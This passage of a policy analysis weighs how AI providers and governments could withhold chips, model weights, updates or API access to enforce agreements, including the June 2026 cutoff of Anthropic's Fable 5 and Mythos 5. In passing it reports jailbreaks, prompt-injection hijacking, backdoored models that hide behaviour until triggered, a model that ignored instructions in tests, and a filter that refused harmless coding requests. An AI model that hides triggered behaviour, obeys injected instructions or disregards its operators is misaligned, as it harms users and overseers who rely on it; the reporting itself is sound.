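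When the chip starts up, it checks its memory for a valid, unused licence. If it finds one, it records the serial number, adds the allowance to a meter and runs normally. The meter counts down with each clock cycle. At zero the chip halts and checks for another licence, and it stays halted if there is none. Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at two billion cycles a second would use up in about six days.

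The licences need no live connection, since an owner can request them by email and load them by hand. The regulator stops a chip by withholding the next licence, and how long this takes depends on how many licences the owner already holds. Petrie suggests letting chips store several so that legitimate work is not interrupted, which would also delay a cutoff.

His design can only enable or disable a chip, so a cutoff would stop a hospital's work as well as a prohibited training run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a milder version, in which a chip could keep running at reduced capacity after its licence expired. That would allow the kind of graduated penalty that Schelling recommended. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a national regulator or a treaty body set the allowances and be able to withhold licences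 from a chip moved to a prohibited country.

Petrie estimated in 2024 that chipmakers could deliver a basic version as a firmware update, perhaps within a year. He wrote that public documents suggested the H100 already had the necessary security features. He expected a sturdier version in hardware to take two to four years. No major chipmaker appears to have put such a licence into its products since. Circuits that count how much computation a chip performs could take longer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them, followed by another four years before enough chips have them.

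#### Location checks

Engineers have made more progress on checking where chips are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a method that times a chip's reply to a trusted server at a known location. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Using several servers can narrow the area further. Avellar and Grunewald think regulators could introduce such checks within about a year, at fairly low cost.

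Nvidia has built something similar, a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence that it announced in December 2025. The tool can indicate which country a customer's chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. Customers decide whether to install it. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that it uses the chips' confidential computing features.

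Congress may require some kind of check. The proposed Chip Security Act would accept inspections, statements by companies or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The American chip industry's trade association called the requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026, but Bill Foster, a congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them. In mid-November negotiators were still deciding whether to include the bill in the annual defence act. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

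A location check takes nothing away from a partner. Avellar and Grunewald stress that their methods detect violations and that enforcement has to follow separately. In the compliance model, better checks raise p, the chance of catching a partner that lets chips be smuggled through its port. They could raise it considerably, because human inspectors are easier to fool than one might expect. American prosecutors alleged in 2026 that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro had staged dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers to stand in for machines already on their way to China.

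A chipmaker could keep the ability to disable chips after delivery by designing them to work only if they pass a location check. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes this requirement for the next generation of AI chips.

#### The case against off switches

Nvidia strongly objects to chips with a built-in way to disable them. Its post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that hackers who gained control of such a mechanism could disable hospitals and air-traffic systems along with everything else, and that it would make foreign customers distrust American technology. The company compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It also cites the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to offer strong encryption while preserving government access. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and users lost confidence.

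Some of this applies only to hidden controls. A partner that signed a restraint agreement would have knowingly accepted the licences, and an expired licence does not give anybody remote access to the chip. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for location checks, similarly argues that software that only reports a chip's location is not a kill switch, because it cannot slow or stop the chip. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in selling chips without conditions.

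But the concern about a single point of failure also applies to open licensing. If the licensing office lost its signing key, suffered a cyberattack or made a mistake, chips across a whole country could stop working within days. Foreign customers' distrust is even harder to answer, because the switch exists so that a foreign government can use it. A partner might well choose slightly worse chips that need no licence.

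### Future supply as a hold on chips already delivered

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, adopted a rule that tries to govern the use of delivered chips without a means of switching them off. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop companies from evading limits on chip shipments by renting the same chips in third countries.

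The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import advanced chips could therefore legally rent them in Malaysia, for example.

The new rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Computing power is significant if it reaches 12 million units of "total processing performance", an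 official measure of chip speed. About 760 H100 chips would reach that threshold, a small number for a modern data centre. Linked data centres count together, and the rule also covers chips whose owner changes their use after delivery.

Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to such companies must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". An operator in Malaysia that ignored the deadline would keep its chips, and they would go on working, but it would risk losing access to the next generation. The threat is much stronger against an operator that plans to expand than against one that already has all the chips it wants. Handing over new model weights only while a partner state keeps up its enforcement works the same way. In both cases, the leverage depends on how quickly what has already been delivered loses its value.

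It is too early to know whether data centres will comply with the rule, and its scope is in dispute. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable, and companies can comment until 19 January. The US government had already attached duties covering later use to individual sales. Licence conditions for chip exports to China, published in the Federal Register (2026) in January, require the buyer to screen remote users and block unauthorised ones.

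The rule also favours forms of supply that are easier to withdraw. It adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the commerce secretary sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore equip its own data centres in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can buy the same chips. Singapore's inclusion complicates trading benefits for enforcement, because Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration against unauthorised transfers of AI technology in the same month.

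### Plain weights

Once a partner has unencrypted weights, the provider cannot stop it from benefiting from them. The partner can copy the file, pass it to others and retrain the model to remove safety limits.

The provider can still withhold things that make the weights more useful, such as technical support, new versions and the chips needed to run the model for millions of people. Withholding software is unlikely to achieve much. Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published in 2019. Because its answers were often offensive, they left out the last piece of code needed to produce text, but users could find substitute code online. Withholding chips, or the cloud services that rent them out, would hurt more because they are much harder to replace.

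The November rule also removed a licence requirement that the United States could have used to set conditions on transfers of weights. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had created an export classification for the weights of certain advanced models. According to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*, the framework required a licence for closed models (those whose weights are not public) if their training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, so the change in November made little immediate difference. But a US government that wanted to license transfers of weights to partners, and refuse the next transfer to a partner that shirked enforcement, would now have to create a new control or rely on more general powers.

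### One licensed holder in each country

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would share the cost of training frontier models. He expects the computers to be in the United States, under American security. He sees two ways the partnership could deliver a trained model.

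The partnership could share a model with its members in two ways. In the first, users in every member country reach the model through a central API, which Belfield considers better for information security and less open to misuse. In the second, the partnership securely transfers the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which adapts the model to local needs and offers its own API to domestic users. Members may prefer this because they want to hold the weights, and because running the model in several places can be faster and more efficient. Inspectors would have to check that the licensees did not copy the weights or train dangerous capabilities into the model.

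Belfield compares the second option to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations under international monitoring. The comparison works for inspection but not for withdrawal. A supplier can stop a reactor by withholding the next fuel delivery, but a model does not use up its weights, so withholding further deliveries would not stop it. Only a sealed deployment with expiring keys would give the provider a similar power, because the model would need new keys to keep running.

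Without a seal, the partnership could revoke the organisation's licence, but the organisation would still have its copy. Somebody in the member country would have to make it stop using the copy, and the member's government would be unlikely to help if it had caused the dispute. The partnership's other sanction would be to exclude that member from later models and chips. One holder per country still has an advantage over open distribution, because inspectors know where the weights should be.

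### A fab

A fab needs a steady supply of parts, materials, software and expert help, much of it from a handful of foreign companies. This makes it a less permanent transfer than it seems, even though the partner can keep the chips it makes.

Lithography machines show how this works. They use light to project circuit patterns onto silicon. For the most advanced chips, they use extreme ultraviolet light, which ASML's machines produce by firing a laser at some 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. The tin gradually dirties the mirror that collects the light, other parts wear out, and the optics have to stay aligned to within a tiny fraction of a hair's width. ASML's engineers work at customers' sites to keep the machines running. In 2024 the company earned about €6.5 billion, more than a fifth of its sales, from servicing and upgrading machines it had already installed.

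To end the benefit, governments would refuse permission for spare parts, software updates and visits by engineers. The machines would stop at different times as the fab used up its stock of parts. It might strip one machine to repair another, and the share of usable chips would fall. Light-sensitive chemicals keep for only months, which limits how far the partner could prepare by stockpiling. The partner could lose design software sooner, since chip designers usually rent it under licences that expire. In May 2025 the US government told the leading suppliers of such software to stop selling to China without an export licence, then lifted the restriction about five weeks later.

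Providers may be able to stop some machines faster by disabling them remotely. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could do this to its extreme ultraviolet machines in Taiwan if China invaded.

The United States could not carry out most of this alone, because ASML is Dutch and many of the chemicals come from Japan. American law does cover some equipment that foreign companies make with American technology, and BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended that coverage. Using these controls against an ally's company over a dispute with a third country would strain relations with that ally.

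China's experience suggests that a fab declines slowly when its suppliers withdraw. SMIC, the country's largest chipmaker, has never received an extreme ultraviolet machine, but it has kept making fairly advanced chips with older equipment, much of which it bought before controls tightened. Any chips a partner's fab made during such a decline would also run for years afterwards. A provider could therefore keep some leverage over a fab after transferring it by threatening to stop servicing it, but stopping would take a long time to have a serious effect.

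### The forms compared

The table assumes that the provider decides on a full cutoff and that the partner does nothing to help.

| Form | Who holds what | Step that ends the benefit | How fast it bites | What the partner keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API access | Provider: weights, chips, accounts | Closing the accounts | Minutes | Past answers, its own data and software |
| Cloud region on the partner's soil | Provider: ownership and management software. Partner: physical control of the site | Closing accounts or services from abroad | Minutes to days; longer if a local company runs it | Data it has copied elsewhere; the hardware, if it seizes the site |
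| Sealed deployment | Partner: machines and encrypted weights. Provider: keys | Not renewing the keys | When the current key expires | Machines and an unreadable file; the model, if the seal fails |
| Chips with expiring licences (proposed) | Partner: chips. Provider or treaty body: licences | Not issuing the next licence | Days to months, depending on stored licences | Chips that stop or slow down |
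| Chips as sold today | Partner: chips | None; the provider can refuse replacements and updates | Years | Working chips |
| Plain weights | Partner: a full copy | None; the provider can refuse new versions and chips | As fast as the weights age | The model |
| Fab | Partner: building, machines, staff. Foreign suppliers: parts, materials, software, expertise | Ending servicing and supplies | Months to years; at once if the supplier can disable machines remotely | The plant in decline, and every chip it has made |

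## How long do transferred weights stay valuable?

A provider that has handed over plain weights can still withhold the next version. In the compliance model, how much this hurts the partner depends on how quickly the old weights lose their advantage (r) and how good the partner's fallback is (a). For most countries the fallback is an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The gap between the best closed and open-weight models matters for both r and a, because American weights give a partner no advantage once it can download an equally good model.

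### How far behind are open-weight models?

The newest estimate dates from 3 December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between each major open-weight model's release and the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

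The scores come from the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The index uses item response theory, according to *开放权重模型比较*, the firm's comparison page for open-weight models. This method estimates a model's ability from which questions it answers correctly and how hard each question is, so it can compare models released years apart.

If the United States had given a partner the weights of Fable 5.1 on the day of its release in early September, the partner's lead over countries without them would have lasted 64 days on this index. The weights of Fable 5, released in June, would have given the partner a lead of at most 148 days, because Kimi K3.1 Pro also beat that model.

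Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. They resampled the test data many times and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples. This standard is generous to open-weight models, and the gap rose to six months when the researchers instead required the open-weight model to have a strictly higher central estimate.

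The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimates longer gaps. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model released in April, about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026), while DeepSeek's own results implied about two. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb) also estimates 2.2 months for this model, using another index from Artificial Analysis.

Much of the disagreement seems to come from the choice of tests. CAISI included some that it had never published, such as PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in a different programming language. Developers can tune their models to public tests, and Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers may do so more aggressively. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and puts the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. A partner's own work resembles a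 private test because developers haven't tuned their models to it, so the longer estimates are probably the better guide to what a partner would notice.

All these estimates also leave out models that companies have not released publicly. A provider could give a trusted partner such a model, and the model's lead would last longer.

### Some uses age faster than others

An average gap hides large differences between tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared that Chinese model, probably the best open-weight model in June, with several leading American models.

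| Task | GLM-5.2 | Best closed model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics for schools (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 99% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91% | 96% |
| Fixing reported software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75% | 90% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 42% | 80% |
| Building attacks on browser software (ExploitBench) | 21% | 57% |

A newer model can hardly do any better on the first two tests. Many everyday uses are similar. A model that translates a tax form well today will translate it just as well in five years, so it keeps its value for that job whatever models others have by then. In a contest, though, a model's value depends on what the opponent is using.

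Cyber defence shows how quickly relative value can fall. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected defenders Claude Mythos Preview. The model could build sophisticated attacks on its own, which helped them find weaknesses before criminals did. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that Z.ai's next open-weight model also had strong abilities of this kind. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but independent testers have found much the same.

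Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a score of 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). That puts it six to seven months behind the best closed models, which had reached 171. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated a gap of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

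*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) then showed what an attacker could do with GLM-5.3. Mozilla publishes the code for security fixes to its Firefox browser before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 used those fixes to find the flaws and built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. A defence agency that had received Mythos Preview's weights in April would still have had the same model in October, but by then attackers could download one close to it.

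Military uses should follow the same logic wherever two sides' models compete directly, although there is much less public evidence about them.

The evidence for office work is mixed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) concludes that both open and closed models can do tasks that take a person less than eight hours, and that closed models lead on longer tasks by about four months. Interconnects, a newsletter on open-weight models, describes tasks becoming much cheaper once an open-weight model can do them, while the best closed models go on to more valuable tasks.

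But Mozilla campaigns for open software, and its eight-hour line looks too simple. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch's researchers gave six models 11 tasks from their own jobs, such as designing graphics and drafting short reports. The open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks, and none of the closed models reliably met Epoch's standards either. For some office jobs, then, no available model is good enough yet, and a newer version would still be worth having.

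What a provider can achieve by making updates conditional on enforcement depends partly on who needs the updates. A hospital that uses the model it already has to summarise patient notes may not care much about losing the next version, but the partner's cyber-defence agency would care a great deal. The provider's leverage would then depend partly on whether that agency has a say in how the government runs its port inspections.

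### What it takes to run the weights

A file of weights is useless without a lot of hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers in the file), according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). At one byte each, they take up 2,800 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the model takes 20 chips. Standard servers have eight chips each, so this requires three servers, which together draw roughly 30 kilowatts before cooling.

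If each chip rented for $3 an hour, running one copy for a year would cost about $630,000. Almost any government could afford that, but one copy can serve only a limited number of people at once, so a whole civil service would need many copies. American developers do not usually publish the size of their best models, so transferred weights could cost either more or less than this to run.

Most countries have few chips of this kind. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. All other countries share the remaining 18 percent.

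A shortage of chips makes both transferred and downloaded weights less useful. Suppose running its own model costs the partner 1 a quarter more than using an API. Its fallback is then worth 3 instead of 4, and the ceiling on enforcement costs under API access rises from 5.4 to 6.3. A partner short of chips therefore depends more on the provider than the open-weight gap alone suggests.

Smaller models ease this problem for undemanding uses. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the best models' performance within a year. A ministry that can accept year-old performance may need only ordinary office hardware.

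Running a large model well also takes skilled engineers. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, its staff reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that they had set the model up properly. On the mathematics tests, scores fell by 5 to 10 percent without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. A partner cut off by the provider would have to work out such details for itself.

After a cutoff, the partner would also have to find its own security fixes, because the provider would send none. A company that hosts a model can repair a flaw for every user at once. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that with downloadable weights, a fix helps only if each operator installs it. If criminals discovered a way to trick the hospital's model into revealing patient records, the partner's own engineers would have to deal with it. Until they did, the model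 could be unsafe to use even if it summarised notes as well as ever.

### Would a Chinese model do?

A partner that wants the strongest fallback will probably turn to a Chinese open-weight model. By Raschka's figures, the best of these is about three months ahead of the best American one.

Chinese models are weaker in cyber operations than their general scores suggest. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On a separate set of 41 browser flaws, it never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the leading models did so about 20 times. Newer Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but an agency that defends against well-equipped attackers would still notice it.

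Low prices are a strong attraction of Chinese models. Kimi K3 finished ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in a general ranking of text models while costing 40 percent less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The saving is less certain against American models of similar ability. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than one such model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven tests, but the difference ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive.

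Some of the security concerns are better supported by evidence than others. Jake Sotiriadis, a former US intelligence officer, cites a CAISI test of an earlier DeepSeek model in a Washington Examiner opinion article, *America’s AI edge is trust. China is betting we’ll squander it* (2026). When testers used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, the model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. It also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives. Sotiriadis adds that researchers have trained models to hide harmful behaviour until a trigger appears, but he accepts that this doesn't prove Chinese models do the same.

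For a government that wants to use a model, resistance to hijacking matters more than refusal of malicious requests. Hijacking means hiding instructions in an email or document so that the model works for an attacker. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI generated new attacks automatically, GLM-5.2 took longer to hijack than other open-weight models but less time than American closed ones. A separate concern is that its successor, GLM-5.3, repeatedly ignored instructions in tests by the security firm Irregular, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

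If a partner state runs a Chinese model on local servers, its data stays in the country and Beijing cannot switch the model off. A ministry might reasonably accept the remaining risks when using the model to draft letters, but not to manage a power grid.

The political risk is harder to estimate. The draft American letter to countries linked to Pax Silica warned them against joining China's AI framework, but a ministry could download a model without joining, and outsiders would struggle to tell which model it runs internally. An ally that openly built its public services on Kimi would take a bigger risk.

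Europe has to weigh this now. According to *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026), the European Union joined Pax Silica in late June and has become much more wary of Chinese technology. Reiners still thinks Chinese open-weight models may prove irresistible, partly because they are much cheaper to run.

A partner that ruled out Chinese models, as a close ally might, could use Ergo and be about six months behind the frontier instead of three. The gap would stay at about six months as long as American companies kept publishing. The United States could discourage them from publishing anything better, but it could not recall Ergo.

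### Back to the compliance model

These measurements suggest a gap of three to nine months. If the weights a partner holds lose their advantage over the best open-weight model evenly during that time, a three-month gap has the same effect on the ceiling as an r of about 0.3, and a nine-month gap has the same effect as an r of about 0.6. Both are well below the 0.8 and 0.95 used in the earlier calculations, so weights seem to lose value faster than in those calculations.

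With the fallback still at 4, API access gives a ceiling of 5.4. Transferring weights and making later versions conditional gives 5.3 with a three-month gap, 5.0 with a nine-month gap, and still 4.5 with a two-year gap. The provider loses more leverage if the partner government is impatient. If the partner counts a benefit next quarter at 80 percent of its value today, instead of 95 percent, the provider loses about a fifth of its leverage with a six-month gap.

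Conditional updates give leverage only where newer versions are worth more to the partner than old ones. For routine work that an old model already does well, the partner loses nothing without updates, so withholding them gives no leverage. API access can still give leverage over such work, but only if the partner has no good fallback.

The values of a below are judgements, because no test score translates directly into one. They are guided by how close the best open-weight models come on each kind of task, and they assume a six-month gap for cyber defence.

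| Use | Fallback (a), if access is worth 10 | Ceiling with API access | Ceiling with weights and conditional updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work, with open-weight models available | 9 to 10 | 0 to 0.9 | 0 |
| Cyber defence, with open-weight models available | 2 to 6 | 3.6 to 7.2 | 3.4 to 6.9 |
| Routine work, without a usable open-weight model | 2 | 7.2 | 0 |

A real partner would have a mixture of uses. Suppose access is worth 10 each quarter, with 8 from routine work and 2 from cyber defence, and an open-weight model can replace 90 percent of the first and 40 percent of the second. Without API access, the partner would lose 0.8 on routine work and 1.2 on cyber defence, which gives a ceiling of 1.8. With weights and conditional updates, only the cyber defence counts, and the ceiling is about 1.0. An API would therefore secure inspections that cost the partner 1.5 a quarter, but conditional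 updates would not. Neither would secure the inspections in the original example, which cost 5.

Throughout this range, the quality of the fallback matters more than how fast the weights age. Tripling the gap from three months to nine lowers the ceiling under conditional updates by only about 5 percent, while raising the fallback from 2 to 9 lowers the ceiling under API access from 7.2 to 0.9. A provider that wants enforcement should worry more about what its partners can download than about whether it offers API access or transfers each new version. The exception is a partner that wants AI mainly for routine work and has no good alternative, because giving it one adequate model would end almost all of the provider's leverage.

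A restraint agreement could make that exception more common. If the agreement slowed the development of stronger models, each new version would improve less on the last, and withholding new versions would matter less. If China also joined and stopped its companies from publishing their best weights, partners would have weaker models to fall back on. API access would then give the provider more leverage than it does today, while weights already transferred to a partner would keep their value for years.

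## Can a cutoff be aimed at one state, and is the threat believable?

The calculations so far assume that the provider can cut off a partner that shirks without cutting off anyone else, and that the partner expects it to do so. In June 2026 the US government ordered foreign users off two of the world's best AI models. The episode is good evidence of how fast and precisely a provider can act, but it tells us little about whether a partner would give in.

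### The June 2026 cutoff

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to anyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations to help them defend computer systems.

Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21pm Washington time on Friday. According to Axios' *Scoop*, it required a licence to supply either model anywhere outside the United States or to any foreign national inside it. Even Anthropic's foreign employees lost access. The order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so that evening it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, but left its older models on.

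An administration official told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, or tricked it into ignoring its safeguards. The administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. It wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which the official thought might take a few weeks. Anthropic later traced the alarm to a report from Amazon, whose researchers had got Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited one. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, another official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem.

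Anthropic complied but objected the same day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. It argued that the flaws were minor and already known, that other public models could find them too, and that nobody could release a new model if the government applied the same standard to every company. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. The company has an obvious interest in playing down the flaws, but its later tests support its case, since every model it tried, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code.

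Allied governments and companies lost the models along with everyone else, and some got them back later than Americans did. On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. The company was still negotiating access for its foreign cyber-defence partners on 30 June, when Lutnick lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Lutnick dropped the licence requirement in exchange for Anthropic's promises to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but refused harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls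 if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

A government can withdraw a model from hundreds of millions of people within hours. But Washington asked nothing of any foreign government in June, and no ally could have regained access by changing its policy. Washington made its demands of Anthropic, which met them in 18 days. The case is therefore better evidence of a government's power over a firm than over a partner state.

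Reiners argued in October that Europeans who saw the order as a "kill switch" had misread it. He thinks it was a knee-jerk response to the jailbreak, and that the administration used export controls because it had no other tool. If the White House wanted to coerce its allies, he writes, it could do so in less self-destructive ways than ordering its most profitable companies to shut off their services.

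Events in January support Reiners on the motive. President Trump wanted Greenland and threatened eight NATO allies with tariffs, then backed away, as a British MP recalled in the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). But a partner also has to plan for future administrations, and the order showed that the power exists. Reiners himself observes that American controls on frontier models have tightened since June.

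### Picking out the right users

Cutting off access by nationality is particularly difficult. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that companies often build a model into internal tools and automated agents, which pass on requests from many people. A French engineer in Ohio might use Fable 5 through her employer's software, and Anthropic would have no way to know she was there.

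Under a restraint agreement, AI companies would have the simpler task of sorting users by state. They already refuse service to whole countries. OpenAI, for example, began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024. Individuals can often get around such a block through a reseller or a VPN, but a health ministry could hardly run its daily work that way.

Some access would survive, though. A hospital in the partner country might buy its scheduling software from a German firm that calls an American model through its own account. That software would keep working if the provider closed the hospital's accounts, and closing the German firm's account would also cut off its customers in other countries. The provider would have to order the German firm to drop the hospital, and then check that it had.

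The most precise cutoff targets named accounts. For example, in 2025 the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), in response to the court's 2024 arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The sanctions made it illegal for American companies to do business with Khan, and the Associated Press then reported that he had lost his Microsoft-hosted email account.

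Who disconnected Khan is still in dispute. Microsoft (2025) confirmed that a sanctioned official had lost access but said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. In February 2026, Microsoft vice-president Hugh Milward told the Business and Trade Committee that disconnecting Khan had been the ICC's decision, "not Microsoft's". The company later asked Parliament to correct that evidence, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. According to Chavez (2026) in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, reporting had indicated that Microsoft warned the court to cut Khan off or lose its service entirely.

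If that is right, the cutoff reached one man only because the company threatened everyone he worked with, and the court's own administrators then singled out his account. A provider could do the same to a partner state by telling its government to disconnect the customs agency or lose service everywhere. If the agency had its own contract, the provider probably wouldn't need to, because it could close the agency's account itself.

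Precise targeting did not make the pressure effective. The United States went on to sanction more than a dozen people connected with the International Criminal Court, and on 9 October 2026 it extended the sanctions to the court itself. Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) reports that the Treasury allowed activities needed to keep the court running for another 180 days. The State Department said this would give the court's member states time to show "meaningful progress" on American concerns. Anderson (2026), in *US sanctions against the ICC*, calls it a six-month ultimatum.

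That ultimatum is a closer parallel to a restraint agreement than the June order is, because it names a target, makes a demand and sets a deadline. The United States also expects its allies to join in. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that if they did not, the United States would dismantle the court "piece by piece" (Lee 2026, *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions*). The court has vowed to carry on. The 180 days end in early April 2027, so the result is not yet known.

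The Treasury also exempted information technology services from the new sanctions. The United States has so far chosen not to make American companies turn off the software, even against an institution it says it wants to destroy. It may have wanted to spare the companies another dispute like the one over Khan's email, but that is a guess.

### Who holds the switch?

Chavez sets out the two main ways the US government can order a cutoff. Under sanctions law, the Treasury can name a person or organisation and bar American firms from serving them. Under export-control law, the Commerce Department can stop the supply of a technology to a named party, a destination or a category of user, such as foreign nationals, or for a type of use.

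These powers differ in how much they would take from a partner. June's letter covered two models from one company. A partner that lost only those could have moved most of its work to another American company's model, perhaps within days. Under the compliance model, such a good fallback would have made the threat weak. To cut a partner off from American AI in general, the government would have to impose sanctions on the partner's agencies, which would bind every American firm, or write a control that covered all the comparable models.

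Legal orders also seem to work better on firms than requests do. Anthropic did not pause its release when the administration asked, but it switched off both models within hours of receiving the letter. But two weeks later, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers when the government only asked, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Seeing what could happen to a company that refused may have influenced OpenAI's decision.

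Firms can still resist. Milward told MPs that Microsoft would defend its government customers in American courts "all the way to the extreme end". Chavez points out that a sanctions order overrides any contract, so the promise can slow a cutoff but cannot by itself prevent one. A delay would reduce the provider's leverage only slightly. Six months of litigation would lower the ceiling on enforcement costs from 5.4 to 4.9, by the formula for delayed cutoffs. A court ruling that struck down the order would weaken the threat far more.

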